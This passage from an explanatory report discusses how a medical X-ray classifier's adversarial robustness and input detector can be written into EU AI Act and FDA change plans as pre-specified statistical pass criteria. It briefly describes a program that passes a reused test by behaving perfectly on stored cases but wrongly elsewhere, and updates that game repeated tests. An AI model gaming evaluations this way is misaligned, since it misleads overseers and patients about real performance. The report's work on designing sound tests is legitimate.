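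The company retrains the X-ray classifier every year and then freezes it, so it does not learn while hospitals use it. The exception may therefore not cover it if a regulator reads "continue to learn" narrowly. The company can also argue that planned yearly retraining is not a substantial modification, whether or not the system learns continuously, because the Act's definition includes only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment.

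The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. This resembles the first two parts of a US plan. However, Article 43(4) does not specify acceptance criteria for each update or what the provider must do when an update fails. If an update performed worse than the documentation described, it would probably no longer be the change that the notified body had assessed, and the provider might need a new assessment.

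The exception also applies only to the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must approve changes to certain devices if the changes could affect safety or performance. A company that satisfied Article 43(4) might still need that approval, so it should write one set of planned changes and tests to serve both laws.

### The postponed dates

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other products that separate EU safety laws already cover. The X-ray company's deadline is therefore a year later than its original date of 2 August 2027.

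Whether Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies directly to medical devices depends on where the Act lists them. They were originally in Section A of Annex I, where Article 15 applies directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the device regulations, to move them to Section B. For products in that section, the Act's technical requirements take effect only through later rules under the product's own law. A manufacturer planning for 2028 therefore has to check which section lists its product before relying on the wording of Article 15.

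### Standards that could supply the test

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a European standards body adopts a standard for one of the Act's requirements, and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet that requirement. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

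For cybersecurity, the relevant document is prEN 18282, whose prefix marks it as a draft. A draft can guide a company's preparations, but it does not give this legal benefit, and a company that builds its tests around one might have to change them when the final text appears.

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, the kind of proof that produces certified accuracy. It could help the X-ray company state and check a mathematical guarantee that its classifier withstands a given change, but it does not establish how large a change the classifier should withstand. Part 3, which ISO and IEC have been developing, covers statistical methods, which are closer to the random changes in probabilistic robustness than to a worst-case attack. Neither part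 gives a presumption of conformity merely by being an international standard.

| Document | Legal force | Relevance to the two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C, US | Binding law | Lets the FDA set performance requirements for planned changes |
| Section 524B, US | Binding law for cyber devices | Requires reasonable assurance of security |
| FDA guidance on change plans, 2025 | Recommendation, but an authorised plan binds its manufacturer | Acceptance criteria of the company's choice |
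| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Draft recommendation | Foreseeable changes, model evasion and discarded images |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Recommendation | General device security |
| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Lists adversarial evasion as a threat |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Binding law, with high-risk duties postponed | Thresholds set beforehand, declared robustness, adversarial examples |
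| prEN 18282 | Draft standard | Cybersecurity of AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Methods for proving robustness |

### Should the rules be more specific?

Tamponi and colleagues (2025) find the AI Act's robustness duties underspecified, as do Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. For example, two companies could test the same classifier, one with FGSM at one grey level and the other with AutoAttack at eight, and report scores of 85% and 0%. A notified body could not determine from Article 15 which of these tests the provider should have used.

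Some of the wording is also hard to apply literally. Making a classifier "as resilient as possible" could mean training it against ever larger image changes until it misread too many ordinary X-rays, which would conflict with the same article's requirement for appropriate accuracy. A sensible regulator would accept a compromise between the two duties, but the Act gives no rule for choosing one. A company therefore cannot know beforehand whether losing three points of accuracy on clean images to gain 20 points on attacked images is expected, optional or a mistake.

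General rules have an advantage, however, because attacks improve. If lawmakers in 2018 had required a minimum score under the attacks known then, thermometer encoding would have looked like an excellent way to comply, even though it made the network less robust. Changing a regulation takes years, whereas a reviewer working under a general duty can ask for a better attack as soon as one exists. A single perturbation budget would also be wrong for many products. A change of four grey levels may be harmless in a photograph but enough to erase the faint edge of a collapsed lung in a medical image.

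These are good reasons not to put a number in the law, but much weaker reasons for letting each company describe its test however it likes. A rule could require every declared robustness figure to state the norm, the budget, the attack and its settings, the test images and how the company counted rejected inputs. Such a rule would not favour any attack or become outdated when a better one appeared, and a reviewer could see that 85% and 0% came from different tests. Standards committees could then add minimum attacks and budgets for each type of device, which they can revise more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

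The US system has the opposite problem. The law is flexible, but once the FDA has authorised a company's plan, replacing an outdated attack in it generally requires a new submission. A company that names a weak attack in its plan therefore gets an easy test for every later update, and the FDA's best opportunity to object is before it authorises the plan.

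## How can these figures be written as a pre-specified bound?

The X-ray company can write each measurement into its change plan as a clause that next year's software must satisfy. A usable clause specifies the patients, the test, the statistic, the pass mark, the confidence level and the consequence of failure. The numbers in the two drafts below are illustrative, and no regulator has set them.

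### A clause for attacked accuracy

> Before each update, an independent custodian will draw 2,000 chest X-rays at random from the past year's adult patients at the listed hospitals, one per patient, and another 500 that show a collapsed lung. The custodian will attack every X-ray with the PGD settings in Annex A. An X-ray counts as correct only if the software gives the right answer at every point of every run, and a rejection counts as an error. The company will release the update only if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower limit on the share of X-rays counted as correct is at least 70% for the 2,000 and at least 65% for the 500. Otherwise the company will record the failure, keep the previous version in use, and not retest the update on these X-rays.

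Annex A would contain the full attack specification. The second pass mark is included because a model could meet the first and still miss many collapsed lungs. If the condition affects 5% of the 2,000 patients, only about 100 would have it.

The Wilson lower limit allows for luck in the choice of X-rays. If p is the share correct among n images, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence, the limit is

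[ p + z²/2n − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the software correctly classifies 720 of 1,000 images under PGD, p is 0.72 and the limit is 69.6%, so the software misses a 70% pass mark. With 1,440 of 2,000, p is still 0.72 but the limit rises to 70.3%, and the software passes. The lowest passing scores are 724 of 1,000 and 1,434 of 2,000.

A company therefore needs software that is comfortably better than the pass mark, or a large test, or both:

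| True share that survives the attack | Chance of passing with 1,000 images | Chance of passing with 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 5% |
| 72% | 40% | 63% |
| 74% | 88% | 99% |

The limit covers only sampling error. Suppose 1,440 of the 2,000 images survive the attack in Annex A, which gives a lower limit of 70.3%, and a year later someone publishes an attack that defeats 500 of those 1,440. Attacked accuracy falls to 47%. The limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the share of such patients' images that would survive the Annex A attack. Robust accuracy can be lower than this limit, however many images are tested.

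### A clause for the detector

> Whenever the company retrains the autoencoder or recalculates its threshold, it will set the threshold at the 995th smallest reconstruction error among 999 calibration X-rays. The custodian will then run the detector on 3,000 other chest X-rays of the kind the product is meant to read, drawn at random from the past year's adult patients at the listed hospitals, one per patient. The company will release the change only if the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on the share rejected is at most 1.5%. Otherwise it will record the failure and keep the previous autoencoder and threshold.

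The upper limit uses the same formula with a plus sign before the z × √ term. The detector passes if it rejects at most 34 (1.13%) of the 3,000 X-rays. If its true false positive rate were 1%, it would pass about 80% of the time. The calibration rule is designed for an average rejection rate of 0.5%, or about 15 X-rays, so a failure would usually mean that the new X-rays differ from the calibration set.

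A detector that never rejected anything would also pass, so the company needs another clause for each kind of unsuitable image it can collect. For example, a clause might require the detector to reject all 59 knee X-rays in a test. A detector that rejects only 95% of knee X-rays would pass that test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%).

### Floors, comparisons and subgroups

The 70% pass mark is an absolute floor. A hospital can understand it easily, and it doesn't depend on the previous version's score. But if the approved classifier scored 80% under attack, an update could score 74% and still pass. A non-inferiority clause, like the one for the FDA's patient monitor, prevents this.

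The company should run both versions on the same X-rays, attacking each version separately. Suppose the approved version classifies 1,440 of 2,000 images correctly under attack and the update classifies 1,430 correctly. The update fails on 90 images that the approved version got right and succeeds on 80 that it got wrong. The estimated loss is half a percentage point. In a paired comparison, which uses the 170 images on which the versions differ, the loss could plausibly be as large as 1.6 points (a one-sided 95% limit). If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the limit would be 2.8 points. With a permitted loss of two points, the update would pass only if the comparison were paired.

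The direction of the test also matters. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules. The first releases an update unless the data show significant harm, while the second releases it only if the data rule out more than the permitted harm. In the paper's example, an update lowers a score by 0.20, the permitted loss is 0.05, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The first rule releases this update 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a company can make the release of a harmful update more likely by testing fewer patients.

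An average can also hide a loss in one group, so Zhang and colleagues check every group separately. In one simulation, an update was slightly worse than permitted in one of 32 groups and better than before in the others. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure looks more alarming than it is, because the loss was only a tenth more than permitted. Still, the first rule got worse as the number of groups grew, because it required stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms.

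If an update has to pass in every group, the company can test each group at the ordinary 5% level without a correction for the number of groups. The company wrongly releases an update only if it passes in a group where it should fail, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But requiring a pass in every group also makes good updates more likely to fail. An update with a 90% chance of passing in each of eight groups has only a 43% chance of passing in all eight, if the results are independent.

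Small groups make this worse. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on real images of handwritten digits, with a permitted loss of three points for each digit and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every update failed, including a set that had raised average accuracy. Their test used a bound that holds for any distribution of scores, and with 36 images its margin of error is about 41 points. Even with the three-point allowance, an update would have had to beat the old network by 38 points on every digit to pass, which was impossible because the old network was already about 95% accurate. The company should calculate this margin before it promises a floor for every age group and scanner.

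A plan can combine all three forms, since each catches a failure that the others can miss.

### Repeated updates and repeated tests

An update that just falls short has a 5% chance of passing each test in the draft clauses. If the company submits 20 such updates, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than permitted. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates cut this to 3.0%.

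Testing every update on the same images also brings back the selection effect. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give an extreme example of a program that passes a reused test every time because it behaves perfectly on every stored test case, but behaves wrongly on everything else.

Their remedy, called continual validation, has two parts. The developer freezes each proposed version before anyone generates its test data, and each update gets a smaller share of a fixed lifetime allowance for mistakes than the update before it. Update r gets 6/(π²r²) of the allowance, so the shares never add up to more than the whole allowance, however many updates follow.

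Suppose the X-ray company wants at most a 5% chance of ever releasing a classifier whose true score under the named attack is below 70%. The first update may use 3.04 percentage points of that 5%, the second 0.76 and the tenth 0.03. With 2,000 new images each time, the pass mark rises from 1,439 correct for the first update to 1,471 for the tenth. If the plan allows exactly ten updates, the company can instead give each one 0.5 percentage points and require 1,453 correct every time. Either way, protection over ten years raises the pass mark by less than two percentage points.

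Sun and colleagues tested the method on two AI agents that carry out statistical analyses. One decides whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product, and the other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. A language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs, and the aim was to keep the false-claim rate at or below 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With continual validation, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best permissible updates would have given.

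With a reused benchmark, the drug agent exceeded 5% in a fifth of the runs. The shopping agent never did, because every seriously harmful update happened to fail on a case that the benchmark covered. Reuse therefore works only if the test set happens to contain cases that expose the harmful updates.

The X-ray company can adopt the shrinking allowance, but it doesn't have unlimited data. Sun and colleagues simulated new studies for every update, whereas the company has to collect and label X-rays from new patients. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 500 collapsed lungs takes about 10,000 X-rays, which the company can afford once a year but probably not once a week.

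Checking results as they arrive is another form of repeated testing. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated updates that were exactly at a 2% limit. Recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five samples and stopping at the first pass wrongly approved 33% of them. The draft clauses avoid this by fixing the number of images beforehand. A company that wants to stop early needs a sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking. The two sequential tests that Usama and Qadir tried wrongly approved 0.05% and 3.3% of the updates.

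### Choosing which update to submit

If each update gets one attempt, the company needs a good way to choose its candidate from the data it already has. Sunaryono's BRIDGE gate is designed for this. It divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and measures its gain on the third, then repeats the process until it has used each part for measurement. It pools the three sets of results and resamples them 20,000 times. The gate accepts the update if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.

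Holding out some of the data to judge the chosen update worked nearly as well as BRIDGE, and between 0% and 3.2% of the accepted updates were false improvements. BRIDGE's advantage was that it accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates from the same data. But it also rejected many useful ones, keeping between 34% and 80% of the updates that the simple rule accepted and that truly gained more than half a point.

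Sunaryono also applied the gate to 12 prediction tasks built from existing health records. The score was net benefit, which here counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Under the simple rule, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements, while none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted were. This evidence is limited because the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and in a comparison across sources the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, with a different main score, after an earlier run on the same tasks failed one of its criteria.

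The accepted updates increased the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000. Of the additional 288, about 91 were true cases and 197 false alarms. The chosen score improved, but a hospital's workload would have roughly quadrupled. A clause that requires one figure to improve should therefore also limit how much other figures can worsen.

BRIDGE cannot replace the custodian's test. It reuses the developer's labelled data, whereas the FDA expects test data to be separate from the data used to train and tune the model. It also tests whether an update is better than the current model, but a better update could still fall below a 70% floor.

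### Showing that nothing else changed

Some updates are supposed to affect only a few images, as when the company retrains the classifier to read images from one new scanner. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare in advance which images the update should affect and publish a cryptographic hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. After training, the company runs the old and new versions on images outside the declared region and measures the share on which their answers differ, which Usama and Qadir call the leakage.

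The count doesn't require diagnoses, because it only compares two answers. If none of the answers differ, 172 images are enough for 95% confidence that leakage is below 2%, even when the company can stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence. The limits for successive updates add up, so four updates with at most 2% leakage each can change at most 8% of answers outside all the declared regions.

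The method has been tried on language models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. In one case, Usama and Qadir trained a model on medical questions, and 9.9% of its answers to other questions changed. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong, so an accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. Training the update to match the old model's answers on unlabelled questions reduced this leakage to 1.4%. They could then certify a limit of 5% after 650 samples. None of the standard updates of this type met even that limit.

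For the X-ray company, such a certificate would support a narrow change like the new scanner. It would be useless for the yearly retraining, which is meant to improve answers on every kind of image, because the declared region would include everything and leave nothing outside it to check. Leakage also counts corrected mistakes as changes. Because the comparison uses ordinary images, two versions could agree on all of them and still differ greatly under attack.

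### A frozen attack or the strongest one?

If Annex A specifies a fixed attack, the company knows what test its next classifier has to pass, and any laboratory can repeat that test. But attacks improve, and developers can train against a known one. Requiring "the strongest current attack" would keep the test up to date with research, but nobody could say beforehand which attack that is or whether a fair update would pass. A 70% floor that was reasonable for one attack may be unachievable for the next.

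Researchers disagree about how long a fixed set of attacks stays reliable, which Talluri lists as one of five contradictions in the literature. Croce and Hein's results support fixed sets, while later work found that new attacks can reverse leaderboard rankings. Talluri also cites an attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

A company can combine the two approaches by using the frozen attack for the floor and newer attacks for the comparison with the approved version. The comparison needs no new pass mark when the attack changes, because both versions face the same attack. Suppose the approved classifier's robust accuracy is 72% under the frozen attack and 45% under a new one, while the update's is 73% and 30%. The update passes the floor but fails the comparison, and it should be blocked because it is less robust to the new attack than the approved version.

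The plan would have to include, from the start, a rule for choosing the newer attack. For example, the rule could be to use the latest public release of AutoAttack (adapted to two classes) available six months before the test, plus one attack designed by the custodian. The FDA might not authorise a test whose details are partly open, because it asks for specific methods, and an attack designed later by an expert is less specific than a list of settings.

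The company needs to make a separate promise about the version already in use. The FDA suggests that a plan's update procedures may include monitoring after release and notification if the device does not work as intended. In that part of the plan, the company could promise to test the current version against new attacks each year and tell hospitals if the score falls below, say, 60%.

### A frozen threshold or a frozen rule?

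Freezing the threshold at 0.012 can be less strict than freezing the rule that computes it, because what 0.012 means depends on the autoencoder. If next year's autoencoder halved every image's reconstruction error, a threshold of 0.012 would let through images that used to score up to 0.024. The false positive rate would fall and the detector would easily meet its clause, but many more knee X-rays would reach the classifier.

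The company should therefore keep the same rule for computing the threshold each time it retrains the autoencoder. A cap on the number itself works only while the autoencoder stays the same, so the threshold stays at 0.012 until the company deliberately recalibrates or trains a new autoencoder. After training a new one, the company computes a new threshold from new calibration images and repeats the tests on normal X-rays and on knee images.

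Recalculating the threshold is an update, even if the network is unchanged. Sunaryono lists a shifted threshold among the changes the gate should check, and Sun and colleagues count decision thresholds as part of a version. The second draft clause follows them because a new threshold can change which patients get an answer as much as a new network can.

### Keeping the test images secret

Keeping test data away from developers, as the FDA recommends, is harder when the test is an attack. For an ordinary accuracy test, a custodian could send images to the software and collect the answers, but a white-box attack needs the images and the model's parameters in the same place. Either the company gives its model to the custodian, as in the first draft clause, or the custodian runs the attack in a sealed system on the company's premises. The first option exposes the company's trade secrets, and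 the second protects the test data only if the system stays sealed.

Secrecy also conflicts with repeatability, because another laboratory needs the same images to check a result. The company can handle this with the method Usama and Qadir use for declared regions. The custodian publishes a hash of the image list before the test, keeps the images secret until the test is over, then releases them to the regulator or a second laboratory. The hash shows that nobody swapped the images. Once the developers have seen the images, they can add them to the training data, so the next update needs a new set.

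The custodian should tell the developers only whether the update passed. A list of the X-rays it failed on would let them fix those cases without improving the software for other patients. The total score will eventually become public, because the FDA recommends that an updated device's labelling summarise its current performance.

Using new images every year makes the scores harder to compare, since one year's cases may be harder than another's. The paired comparison solves this by running the approved version on the new images as well.

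### Automated gates

Software companies commonly run automatic tests that block a release if any fails, and a robustness test can be one of them. Talluri's AUTO-ART is an open-source example with more than 50 attacks. It starts with two quick checks. The first, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, measures how well the network's internal features separate the classes and takes about a thirtieth of the computing time of an attack. The second looks for gradient masking by measuring whether an attack has converged. AUTO-ART then runs the slower attacks and reports the worst result over several kinds of change. It writes the results in a standard format that release systems can read and links them to frameworks such as the EU AI Act.

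Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations that the quick checks flagged for gradient masking did have it. That figure doesn't show how many masked models the checks missed, and a miss is more dangerous for a regulator than a false alarm. The index ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. At 0.81, ignoring ties, the two methods put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. Rankings are most likely to be wrong when two models are close together, as an update and its predecessor are likely to be. Talluri also notes that researchers validated the index only on convolutional networks, a common older design for image software. A quick check can save time by rejecting weak candidates early, but it should not be used to approve a release.

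An automatic gate has a clear advantage over a person because it applies the same rule when a deadline is near. But it also means extra attempts take almost no effort. A developer could submit 100 candidates overnight and release whichever one passed. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, this search produced a harmful release 97.5% of the time. The gate for the final test should therefore log every attempt, count each one against the lifetime allowance and block reruns on images it has already used. Gates that developers use for practice need their own images.

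Some companies may go further and let an AI system choose or judge the updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, which suggests that companies could benchmark modified devices again and raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another. The discussion paper does not specify what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update under its change plan. Under this proposal, the X-ray company could let an AI system pick the candidate update, but its release would still depend on the custodian's test.
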